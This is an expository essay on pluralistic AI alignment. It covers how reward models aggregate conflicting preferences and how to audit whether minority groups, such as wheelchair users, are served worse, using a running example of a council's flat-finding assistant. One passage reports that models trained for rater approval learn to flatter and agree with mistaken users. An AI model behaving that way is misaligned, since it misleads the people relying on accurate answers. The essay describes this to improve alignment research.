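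*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list, including overlapping groups. Its algorithm keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for her groups. After a user compares answers, the algorithm updates the mixes for all her groups and gives more weight to any group whose mix would have done better than the blend. With enough data, the same limit on distortion holds for each group, measured against the best single mix for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, the group's distortion can approach 1, so wheelchair users would almost always get A.

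They tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, which learns from the whole population's preferences. Offering all four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better with no training than with ordinary Nash learning.

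The ratings came from real people, but the researchers generated the comparisons from them and chose the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. They also had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 play 16 personas and rate six explanations of why the sky is blue. The figures were similar, 1.07 against 1.36, but they are weaker evidence because models that imitate groups tend to understate the differences within them. To use the method, the council would have to list the groups in advance and know which of them each user belongs to.

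### Reproducing the split in opinion

Another approach gives every view influence in proportion to its support. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward function with an ensemble, a set of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to one. The ensemble is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers,

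$$\sum_{j\,:\,r_j(A) > r_j(B)} \alpha_j \;=\; \text{the share of annotators who prefer } A \text{ to } B$$

In the example, an ensemble that gives a weight of 0.8 to a function preferring B and 0.2 to one preferring A would fit the split perfectly. Developers don't need to know who the annotators are, but they need several people to judge each pair to measure the split accurately. The number of functions required depends on how accurate the ensemble has to be, not on the size of the population. Halpern and colleagues also report that the ensembles they trained matched the splits better than the best possible single reward function.

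The ensemble keeps the minority's view, but wheelchair users benefit only if the assistant uses the ensemble well. If the assistant picks a reward function at random for each request, wheelchair users get A one time in five. It could instead show answers based on every function, which would give wheelchair users what they need but give everyone else more to read. Conitzer and colleagues similarly suggest using voting rules to select several answers that represent the voters, then listing them all as bullet points. Or, if the user says something about herself, the assistant could use the function that best matches it.

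Anonymous splits also can't reveal the real groups, because many different populations would produce the same splits. Suppose 20% of annotators prefer answers that mention steps and 20% prefer answers that mention benches. These could be the same people or two separate groups, and an ensemble built for either case would be perfectly calibrated. If the developers guess wrong, someone who needs to know about both steps and benches may never find a reward function that fits her.

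Halpern and colleagues worry that an ensemble might include extreme views, and prove that developers can remove the most unusual functions without losing too much calibration. They measure how unusual a function is by how often it disagrees with a random annotator. On the flat-hunting pair, the wheelchair users' function, which prefers A, disagrees with 80% of annotators, while the function that prefers B disagrees with 20%. If developers removed every function that disagreed more than three times as often as the one that disagreed least, they would remove the wheelchair users' function. In real data, where people disagree about many other things, that function would probably stand out less.

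### A model for each kind of person

Since A and B suit different people, the council could try to give each resident the right one. This raises the average to 2.8, higher than any single answer can achieve. Gârbacea argues that personalisation serves people with minority preferences much better without making anyone else worse off. This seems correct for a list of flats.

It is difficult to know which group a user belongs to. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, infers a hidden variable for each user from her choices and makes the reward depend on it, so nobody has to label the groups. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how well such inference could work in the example. If a user picks A over B once, the probability that she belongs to the minority rises from 20% to 48%, and after three such choices it reaches 93%. For a group that makes up 1% of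 users, three choices would raise it only to 34%. The inference also requires choices related to access, so a user who has spent a year asking the assistant for recipes may be indistinguishable from other users.

Other methods try to correct an imbalance during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to a request and reinforces those that score above the average of the batch. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this favours the most common preferences and users who are easy to please. They compare each answer with the past scores of the user's own group instead:

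$$\text{advantage} = \frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $R$ is the answer's score, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of past scores for preference group $p$. A score of 0.4 therefore counts as a success for a group that usually gets 0.3 and a failure for one that usually gets 0.8.

In a test on real viewing histories, a model trained this way chose the film a user watched next from four candidates 65.77% of the time, compared with 63.79% for ordinary GRPO. That is a small gain on a task about taste in films. The method also needs to know each user's group during training. For the film test, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to group users by their profiles. A test on book reviews had no user profiles, so they used the star rating as a substitute for the group.

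Reports of much larger gains deserve suspicion. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% by training a separate reward model for each cluster of raters. But all 60 raters were simulated, and the baseline was less accurate than random guessing. The two groups labelled as minorities had 20 raters each, as many as the "majority", so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a group smaller than the others.

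Gârbacea concedes that personalisation can create filter bubbles, lock people into their past values and make them easier to manipulate, and therefore wants safety limits that apply to everyone. Lock-in could affect a resident who needed ramps while her hip healed and still gets routes with ramps a year later. The council could have the assistant ask whether she needs step-free access today, so that it relies less on guessing from her past choices.

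### Limits that no majority can override

The council could also take some questions out of the vote. It might require every list of flats to state whether the entrance has steps, and let preferences decide only among answers that meet this requirement, which rules out B. The requirement protects residents equally well whether they are one in five or one in ten thousand, and nobody has to measure how strongly people feel. The majority would lose very little if the assistant wrote "step-free" beside the relevant addresses.

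People disagree about what should give such requirements their authority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms that suit their social role, such as housing adviser, and that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed on. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferences as the target, but don't trust negotiation to replace them. They argue that even coherent preferences that a community considers legitimate often lead societies into dysfunction, and that negotiating with people who hold bad values could lead to endorsing those values.

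They propose instead that an AI system should aim for competence within fixed limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and that people's differing values should count only where they respect those limits. They argue that ratings can't set these limits because ratings encourage flattery. People say they want honest and accurate answers but tend to reward answers that agree with them, so models trained for approval learn to agree with users who are wrong.

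That is a strong argument against letting ratings settle questions of fact. If most raters wrongly believe that a station has a lift, the assistant shouldn't tell a wheelchair user that it does. But the floor gives minorities only limited protection, because everything in list B could be accurate and lawful. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty rules out strategic omissions made to win approval. The missing steps might count as such an omission, but leaving them out could also be a reasonable attempt to be brief.

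A standard of competence looks more promising, because it would judge advice by its results instead of by users' satisfaction, and a wasted trip is a bad result. But the user's goal determines which results count under this standard, and a resident who hasn't mentioned her wheelchair hasn't fully stated her goal. Somebody still has to decide that the assistant should allow for wheelchair users who don't identify themselves. Wheelchair users seem more likely to get that requirement adopted through negotiation than to find it already written into a benchmark.

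Negotiation mainly protects the people who take part, and if it ends in a majority vote, it may not protect even them. It seems sensible to check factual claims against evidence and to negotiate norms, giving a veto to the people each norm is supposed to protect.

Fixed requirements can also make listings too long. If forty groups each win a mandatory line in every listing, residents who tire easily when reading may lose out. Requirements may also conflict. Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as the fallback when no answer satisfies every constraint, but a refusal would leave residents without help finding a flat.

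### Harder cases

MaxMin-RLHF and the methods that cluster users put each person in exactly one group. But a deaf wheelchair user needs both a level entrance and a flashing doorbell, and one of those needs will look unusual in whichever group she is put. A separate model for every combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics would mean 1,024 models, many with hardly any data.

Brodkey and colleagues avoid this by blending, and adding more groups to their list only slightly increases the data they need. But their guarantee covers the average for wheelchair users and the average for deaf people, not the result for people who belong to both groups. A deaf wheelchair user might get an answer about entrances half the time and one about doorbells the other half, but never one that covers both. The council could add deaf wheelchair users to the list as a separate group, but that group would be very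 small.

Under the same guarantee, the total number of comparisons required is inversely proportional to the group's share, so a group of 1% needs twenty times as many as a group of 20%. If the council misjudges the scores of 1% of residents, the citywide average hardly changes, but maximin will adjust the whole assistant to suit preferences that nobody has if the mistake makes that group look the worst off. A fixed requirement avoids both the need for data and the effects of such mistakes, because it doesn't depend on estimates.

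Some minority preferences deserve no protection. Suppose 5% of the assistant's users are landlords who strongly prefer not to rent to disabled tenants. Averaging counts this preference in full, and maximin gives it priority if these landlords are the least satisfied group. An ensemble that samples in proportion would follow their preference in one answer out of twenty, and a personalised assistant might help each of them find a pretext for turning disabled applicants away. Removing unusual reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because it selects for rarity rather than harm, and wheelchair users' preferences may be just as rare. All of these methods need an external limit, such as a ban on discrimination.

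Personalisation can't help when everyone has to share the result. Suppose a council uses a system trained on residents' preferences to choose a street layout. Wheelchair users want the pavement level with the road, while blind residents who use a cane rely on the kerb to find the pavement's edge. Averaging these preferences requires the council to compare the danger to blind residents with the exclusion of wheelchair users.

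Proportional influence makes even less sense for streets than for answers. If the council made a random fifth of its streets step-free, about one in 3,000 five-street routes would be step-free from end to end. Maximin has more appeal because it picks the layout that is least bad for whoever it hurts most, but the council would still need to find out how bad each layout is for each group. A third layout may be better, one that keeps the kerb but lowers it at crossings, with textured paving that a cane can detect. Someone has to propose that layout, because a rule for choosing between two options can't produce a third.

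### Why no rule restores an unrecorded value

Methods that combine preferences can only use preferences that were recorded. Suppose a fifth of the residents in one city need benches along their routes, while nobody in another city does. The annotators in both cities are people who never need to sit down, and they make identical choices. Any rule for combining preferences will produce the same assistant for both cities from this identical data, however much weight the rule is designed to give to minorities.

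In the city that needs benches, no annotator needs a bench, so none of these methods can protect the people who do. Averaging includes no scores from them. Maximin protects the worst-off of the groups it identifies, and they aren't one of those groups. The ensemble accurately reproduces the annotators' opinions, which don't include theirs. Counting each of their comparisons ten times changes nothing because they made none. The assistant may still mention benches, but not because of how the council combined people's preferences.

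A fixed requirement about benches, like the written principles for an AI rater, doesn't have to come from the data. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that representatives may have to speak for small children and animals, whose preferences developers can't easily collect. A disability organisation could likewise speak for residents missing from the ratings, but the tenant who wants to stay near her sister has no organisation to represent her.

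## How can one test whether a known group is served worse?

The council knows that some residents need step-free access, so it can ask those residents to compare answers and check how often its reward model would have made the same choices. It can't weigh a need that nobody has recorded.

### The basic test

The council recruits some residents who need step-free access and some who don't, and has both groups compare pairs of answers. It then checks whether the reward model gives the higher score to the answer each resident chose. The share of matches within each group is the model's agreement with that group, and guessing would produce about 50%.

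The test should use comparisons and people that are new to the model. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a reward model 25 times, each time on a different selection of users. The model usually predicted a comparison better when that comparison was in its training data. If the council tested most residents on comparisons from the training data and wheelchair users on new ones, it would find a gap even if the model served both groups equally well.

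It helps if the two groups judge the same pairs, because then a gap can't come from one group getting harder questions. But pairs drawn from ordinary requests will rarely involve stairs. The council could add pairs based on requests that each group's members wrote, and report the two sets of results separately.

It should also report each group's results separately. If the model matches 70% of choices for 98% of residents but does no better than guessing for the other 2%, its overall agreement is still 69.6%. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of slides from the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, recommends giving every group's figure with a confidence interval and setting a minimum that no group may fall below. The slides also describe a feedback loop in which people who get poor help use a system less, so it learns less about them and helps them even less. A test before launch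 can't detect that loop, so the council would need to repeat the test after launch.

### How many people to ask

Even a reasonably good reward model can miss more than a third of people's choices. The one in *PEBS* (2026), which learned from PRISM, matched 64% of the choices of 278 people who were not in its training data. Suppose the council wants to be able to distinguish 60% agreement in one group from 70% in the other. The number of comparisons it needs from each group is

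$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3\,]}{(0.7-0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if there is one.

This formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they aren't when one person makes many of them. If the model misjudges what a resident wants once, it will probably do so again. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how much more alike two results from the same rater are than two from different raters, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). With $m$ comparisons per rater, the council has to multiply $n$ by

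$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each rater makes 20 comparisons and $\rho$ is 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The council then needs about 1,024 comparisons from 52 raters in each group. Asking each rater for more comparisons saves surprisingly few raters:

| Comparisons per rater | Comparisons per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 52 |
| 67 | 2,683 | 41 |
| 200 | 7,378 | 37 |

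The second and third rows are realistic. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper on Meta's Community Alignment dataset, the median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Even with unlimited comparisons per rater, the council would need at least 36 raters. The value $\rho = 0.1$ is also an assumption, which a small pilot could replace with an estimate. If $\rho$ were 0.3, the council would need 119 raters making 20 comparisons each.

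Random recruitment is a poor way to find these people. If the group makes up 2% of the pool, the council would have to recruit about 2,600 people to get 52 members on average, and roughly half the time it would still fall short. PRISM has only 1,500 participants. The council should therefore oversample, which means recruiting enough members that the group's share of the sample is larger than its share of the population. This doesn't distort the group's own figure, and the council can give the group less weight when calculating an average for the whole city.

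The council can save some effort if it already has thousands of fresh comparisons from other residents. Their agreement is then known almost exactly, so only the smaller group adds much uncertainty, and 28 raters from that group are enough. Smaller gaps require many more raters. To tell 66% from 70%, the council would need about 310 in each group. Few cities have 310 residents with the same rare illness, so failing to find a small gap for such a group is very weak evidence that none exists.

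### Allowing for inconsistent answers

People sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair twice, and no model can predict a choice that the person wouldn't repeat. The council can measure how often this happens by hiding a few repeated pairs among the others.

Let $q$ be the chance that a resident's choice matches her settled preference. If her lapses are independent, she repeats her choice with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Let $m$ now stand for how often the model picks the answer she really prefers. The council will then observe

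$$\text{agreement} = mq + (1-m)(1-q)$$

Suppose residents who can climb stairs repeat 82% of their choices and wheelchair users repeat 68%, so $q$ is 0.9 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. If the model picks the truly preferred answer 75% of the time for both, the observed agreement is 70% for the first group and 65% for the second, and the five-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how consistently the two groups choose.

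The correction needs care, because inconsistency can itself be a sign of bad service. If both answers send a wheelchair user up a flight of stairs, she has little reason to prefer either and may pick at random. Correcting for her inconsistency would then hide some of the bad service the council is trying to detect. The council could check for this by asking raters whether either answer would have been any use to them.

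Repeats from one or two people aren't enough either. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), a single rater unknowingly scored eight items twice on nine numerical scales. The two scores were identical 54.2% of the time and within one point of each other 86.1% of the time, and consistency varied substantially between the scales. (An exact match is harder on a numerical scale than in a choice between two answers.)

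Groups also differ in how much their members agree. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a language model's answers to prompts about gender. The study measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.44 among Black participants, 0.35 among White participants and 0.33 among conservatives. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) reports that women's ratings closely resembled one another, whereas some pairs of men disagreed far more than others.

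If a group's members split 60 to 40 on every pair, a model that gives everyone the same scores can't match more than 60% of their choices. The council shouldn't correct for this kind of disagreement, which may reflect real differences in what the members want.

### What audits of reward models have found

Much of this research began with language models' opinions. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues published OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research polls of Americans, to measure whose views language models reflect. According to Gârbacea's summary, the models' views matched those of liberal, educated and Western people more closely than those of others. However, polls of Americans can't establish whether models match Western people better than everyone else.

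Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the same approach to seven open-source reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to a poll question. Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to one, then measured how close these shares were to the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models differed greatly in how well they matched people overall, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 for all PRISM respondents. But they tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education, which is the opposite of what Gârbacea's summary would suggest about education.

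A weakness of Elle's method is that its results depend on the scale of a model's scores. Doubling all the scores would not change which answer the model ranks higher in any comparison, but it would concentrate the shares on the highest-scoring answers and so change the match. A model whose scores are close together will also tend to resemble groups with evenly divided opinions. Answering a poll is different from choosing between two pieces of advice, so these figures don't show how often the models would fail members of each group.

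Elle also tested the models on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. The models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women. Telling a model which group to answer for hardly brought its answers closer to that group's opinions, so the council shouldn't assume that a wheelchair user can correct its reward model by mentioning her wheelchair. The council would have to test this on requests about access.

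Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, come closer to the basic test. They checked how often a general-purpose reward model matched the choices of PRISM participants in seven countries, and then trained it further on choices from each country:

| Country | General model | After training on that country's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
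| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |

For Mexican participants, the general model was barely better than guessing. But PRISM participants chose their own topics, so part of the 12-point gap between Mexico and South Africa may come from what people asked about. Only 15% of each country's participants were in the test set, so some of these figures probably depend on very few people.

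*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and on the same pairs translated by fixed rules into African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Accuracy was four percentage points lower on average after translation, and up to seven points lower, with a statistically significant drop for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, a model scored an answer offering emotional support to someone whose sick dog had to be put down higher than a refusal to help, but after translation it scored the refusal higher.

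Because the same pairs appear in both versions, differences in subject can't explain the drop. But Mire and colleagues assumed that the better answer stays better after translation, and didn't ask speakers of African American Language which answers they preferred. Awkward translation may also explain some of the drop, since human judges gave part of the method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When the models scored 2,365 texts that people had written in both varieties, the results were mixed, and slightly more models favoured African American Language than standard English.

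The models also favoured replying in standard English to people who wrote in African American Language. Whether that is a failure depends on what those people want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language gave lower trustworthiness ratings to a chatbot that used it than to one that used standard English.

A more recent audit, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), tested 27 reward models for stereotypes and looked closely at five leading ones. These five tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but to prefer stereotypes about gender and occupation, so their average bias across all four categories could be near zero. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores were better at avoiding racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56) but, if anything, worse at avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37).

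*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports that the best reward models are also fairer. However, it compares the average scores that models give across demographic groups, not how often the models match each group's choices. A model's choice between two answers depends only on the gap between their scores, so differences in average score are weak evidence that a group is served worse.

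### How a gap can mislead

A study that compares many groups will probably find a gap somewhere by chance. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of models that score images, compared seven populations, which makes 21 pairs. The largest difference for one model had a p-value of 0.014, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in any one pair 1.4% of the time. If the 21 comparisons were independent, at least one would reach 0.014 by chance about a quarter of the time. A single test of all seven populations together gave a p-value of 0.422, which is no evidence of a difference.

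*GRASP* (2023), a framework for testing whether ratings differ by group, can also examine combinations of traits, such as young men. Combining traits makes the problem worse because the number of combinations grows very quickly. The council can avoid this by naming the groups it will test before it sees any results.

How people were recruited can also produce a gap. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did markedly worse on unseen comparisons from Community Alignment users with no more than a secondary education. These users didn't differ from the rest in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them came from a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had added to reach less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the gap has more to do with the recruitment wave than with education.

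The council could easily make the same mistake. If it recruits wheelchair users through a disability organisation and everyone else through an online platform, a gap between the two groups might reflect the difference between volunteers and paid workers. It could reduce this risk by asking the organisation to also recruit members' neighbours or relatives who can climb stairs.

The choice of test pairs also affects the measured gap between groups. Oh and colleagues ran a second test using only pairs on which the general model disagreed with a country's participants. Even models trained on that country's choices in the ordinary way matched the participants on only 27% of these pairs on average, but the selection guaranteed a difficult test. Comparing that figure with another group's agreement on all pairs would greatly exaggerate the gap.

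Some pairs are also easier to predict because one answer is clearly better. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that when several annotators agreed on an answer, another was more likely to agree with them if their preference was strong. A group that happens to judge more close calls will therefore show lower agreement.

Even the wording of the test can change the result. In one of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests, models scored pairs of short scenarios, one morally acceptable and one not. The model with the highest RewardBench score rated the acceptable scenario higher in only 39.4% of cases, but in 99.6% when the prompt included an instruction about what to look for. If the council's prompts suited one group's questions better than another's, the council could mistake a problem with its test for a problem with its reward model.

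### Does a rating mean the same thing in every group?

Tests that use ratings also need to check for measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing, on the same scale, in every group. Without it, a 5 from one group may not mean the same thing as a 5 from another.

Ali and colleagues found that Black participants rated the same answers as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and that men rated them as 18% less toxic than women did. Given the study's statistical model, these percentages probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale. The groups may have perceived the answers differently or used the scale differently, and the ratings are consistent with both explanations.

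A Rasch model can help to separate them. It places raters, questions and the things they judge on one scale. For a yes-or-no question,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \theta - \delta - \lambda$$

where $\theta$ is how much of the quality the judged item has, $\delta$ is how hard it is to get a yes on this question, and $\lambda$ is the rater's severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes an example with ratings of hate speech. The researchers first built the scale from people's ratings, then kept the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties fixed while they worked out where language models belonged on it as raters.

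The council could use the same idea to compare residents. Suppose it shows everyone the same routes and asks whether each one is well signposted and whether it is easy. Residents who can climb stairs say yes to each question 73% of the time (log-odds of 1). Wheelchair users say yes to "well signposted" 50% of the time (log-odds of 0) and to "easy" 12% of the time (log-odds of −2). If they were just stricter raters, their log-odds would be about one point lower on both questions. They are three points lower on "easy", so the word probably means something different to them.

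This reasoning assumes that "well signposted" means the same to both groups, which it might not if signs are placed above a wheelchair user's eye level. At least one question has to serve as the common reference, and the council can't tell which from the ratings alone. It would have to ask residents what they took "well signposted" to mean.

Asking people to choose between two answers avoids differences in how harshly they rate, but not in how they interpret the question. If the council asks which route is easier, a wheelchair user may think of gradients while her neighbour thinks of the number of turns. The council shouldn't correct for this difference, because it is part of what the reward model has to learn.

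### Retraining without a group's data

A gap shows that a model predicts one group's choices less well, but not whether more data from that group would help. To find out, the council can train one reward model on everyone's comparisons, a second without those of wheelchair users, and a third without an equal number of comparisons from other residents chosen at random. It needs the third model because removing any data can make a model worse. The council then tests all three on new comparisons from wheelchair users.

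If the second model does worse than the third, wheelchair users' comparisons contained information that other people's didn't. If all three do equally well, other residents' choices were apparently a good substitute. If all three do equally badly, there may have been too few comparisons from wheelchair users, or the majority's comparisons may have outweighed theirs. Training a fourth model that gives wheelchair users' comparisons extra weight would help distinguish these explanations. If agreement still doesn't rise, the model may lack necessary information, such as whether the person asking can climb stairs.

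Several studies come close to this design. Oh and colleagues gave a model extra training on one country's choices. Agreement with Mexican participants rose by nine points, while agreement with South African participants fell by two. But the general model had not been trained on PRISM, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM's conversations. Training the general model on an equal number of choices from other countries would show how much.

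Verhoeven and colleagues left each user out of five of the 25 training runs. But they chose whom to leave out of each run at random, so other members of the same group usually remained in the data. They recommend that future tests hold out whole groups of users.

Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberal or White participants' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. So it matters whose ratings a model learns from. But another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers, rather than members of these groups. One would have to ask Black participants which model's answers they prefer to learn whether a model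 trained on White participants' ratings serves them worse.

### Why equal agreement can hide unequal harm

Agreement counts every comparison equally, however serious the consequences of a miss. Suppose the reward model matches 70% of the choices of residents who can climb stairs and 70% of the choices of wheelchair users. In 100 comparisons from each group, it misses 30. For residents who can climb stairs, all 30 misses are about matters such as length or tone. For wheelchair users, 20 are about such matters, and in the other 10 the model favours a route they can't use. If a miss about length or tone has a weight of 1 and an impassable route has a weight of 10, the weighted total is 30 for the first group and 120 for the second.

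The model could get every comparison about access wrong and still agree with wheelchair users about 70% of the time overall. This would happen if one in ten of their comparisons depended on access and the model got 78% of the rest right. The council should therefore report agreement on comparisons about access separately, and ask wheelchair users which mistakes would matter most to them.

An unequal result can also be less serious than it looks. If the model agrees with older residents less often only because they like longer greetings, the gap is real but does them little harm.

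Finally, agreement measures the reward model, but residents use the assistant, and training the assistant can magnify small errors in the reward model's scores. The council could test the assistant directly by asking members of both groups to use it to find three flats to view, then counting how many of those flats each person could enter.

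## How can one detect values that the data never recorded?

To check whether a reward model agrees with wheelchair users as often as with everyone else, the council needs to know who uses a wheelchair and to have comparisons in which access makes a difference. For many values it has neither. For example, nobody keeps a list of tenants who want to live near a particular person, so the council can't work out how often the model agrees with them.

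Even when the council knows which group to check, the comparison fails if the data lacks answers that would reveal the group's value. Suppose residents with chronic fatigue judge a hundred pairs of routes, and none of the descriptions mentions a bench. The reward model could match all their choices without learning anything about benches. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call a preference "measurable" if the answers in a dataset differ in the relevant way, and "expressed" if that difference also predicts which answer people choose. A preference for benches is not measurable in the council's data, so collecting more choices between the same answers would not help, whoever made them.

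There are still ways to look for such values. Each has its own blind spots, so the council would do best to combine several.

### Looking for unexplained disagreement

When people with different needs judge the same answers, their disagreement leaves a trace in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning to find it. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, while theirs gives each answer a range of scores, which is wide if the answer's worth seems to depend on hidden context. In one version, each answer has a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and

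$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap into a probability. Training looks for the means and spreads that make the recorded choices most likely.

An answer's spread affects how often it beats stronger and weaker rivals. If two answers have a mean of 0 but spreads of 3 and 0.5, the first beats a strong rival (mean 2, spread 0.5) about 26% of the time and the second does so 0.2% of the time. Against a weak rival (mean −2, spread 0.5), the first loses about 26% of the time and the second almost never loses. A list that describes every entrance might have a wide spread like the first answer, because some raters need it and others find it tedious.

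To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest, $1-r^2$, comes from hidden context.

The method was tested on HH-RLHF, a dataset whose hidden context was known to be an even mix of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. The categorical version in the table replaces the mean and spread with probabilities for a fixed set of possible scores.

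| Training data | $r^2$, mean and spread | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The mixed data had the lowest $r^2$ in both versions, as it should. But the mixed data scored 0.53 in one version and harmlessness alone scored 0.53 in the other, so no single cutoff can identify a dataset with a problem. The council would have to compare datasets using the same version.

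The council would learn more from individual answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the ones that hidden context seems to affect most. The result would be positive if some feature, such as directions involving stairs, appeared much more often in the answers with the widest spreads than in randomly chosen answers. The council could then ask the raters why they disagreed. Inconsistent raters also widen the spread, so the council should repeat some pairs here too, to see how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness.

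An even mix of two aims is also easy to detect. But if only one rater in a hundred needs a bench, the 99-to-1 split looks much like a misclick.

The method can't detect people who are absent from the data, and their absence can make the data look better. In the table, removing every harmlessness comparison raises $r^2$ from 0.53 to 0.89. A council that judged its data by $r^2$ alone would prefer a dataset missing half of what the raters were asked to judge.

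### Comparing interviews with what the model has learned

When asked an open question, residents can mention a need that appears in none of the assistant's answers. The council could interview residents about how they choose a route or a flat, without showing them any answers, and list the themes they raise. It could then compare this list with the features that distinguish the answers in its preference data.

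To find those features, Movva and colleagues convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then breaks each pair's difference down into about four of 32 reusable features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in a few words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers discard descriptions that don't fit new pairs, then check which features predict people's choices after accounting for answer length.

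They applied this to seven preference datasets and found that what a dataset can measure depends heavily on how its creators generated the answers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers reflecting diverse values, so its answers differed more in content. If the council just samples several answers from one model, they might all describe the same footbridge and differ only in tone.

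Suppose residents mention benches in the interviews. If no feature concerns benches, the answers may never have differed in that respect. If a feature does concern benches but doesn't predict choices, the raters may have been indifferent or divided.

If raters seem to dislike benches, the council should read the pairs of answers they compared before concluding that they do. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability did 34 percentage points worse, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those requests. A reward model might still learn to penalise sustainability in requests where it is relevant.

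A theme's absence from the feature list suggests, but doesn't prove, that the data never recorded it. On average, the features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so the model had learned a good deal that they didn't capture. Rare themes are especially easy to miss. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that sparse autoencoders can reduce their error by splitting a common feature into finer pieces, possibly leaving rarer ones out.

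Movva and colleagues also compared their features with reasons that some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is good evidence that the features are meaningful, but because a third of the explanations matched by chance, the council shouldn't rely on a language model alone to match its interviews to features.

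The council should therefore test the reward model directly, with pairs of answers that are identical except that one mentions a bench. If residents who brought up benches consistently choose the answer with the bench and the model doesn't score it higher, the model has missed something they value. The council should try several wordings, such as "bench", "seat" and "somewhere to rest". *Reward Auditor* (2025), an audit of 26 reward models, found that changes in the style of answers caused more problems for the models than controlled changes to requests, and suggests that some models may rely on superficial word matching.

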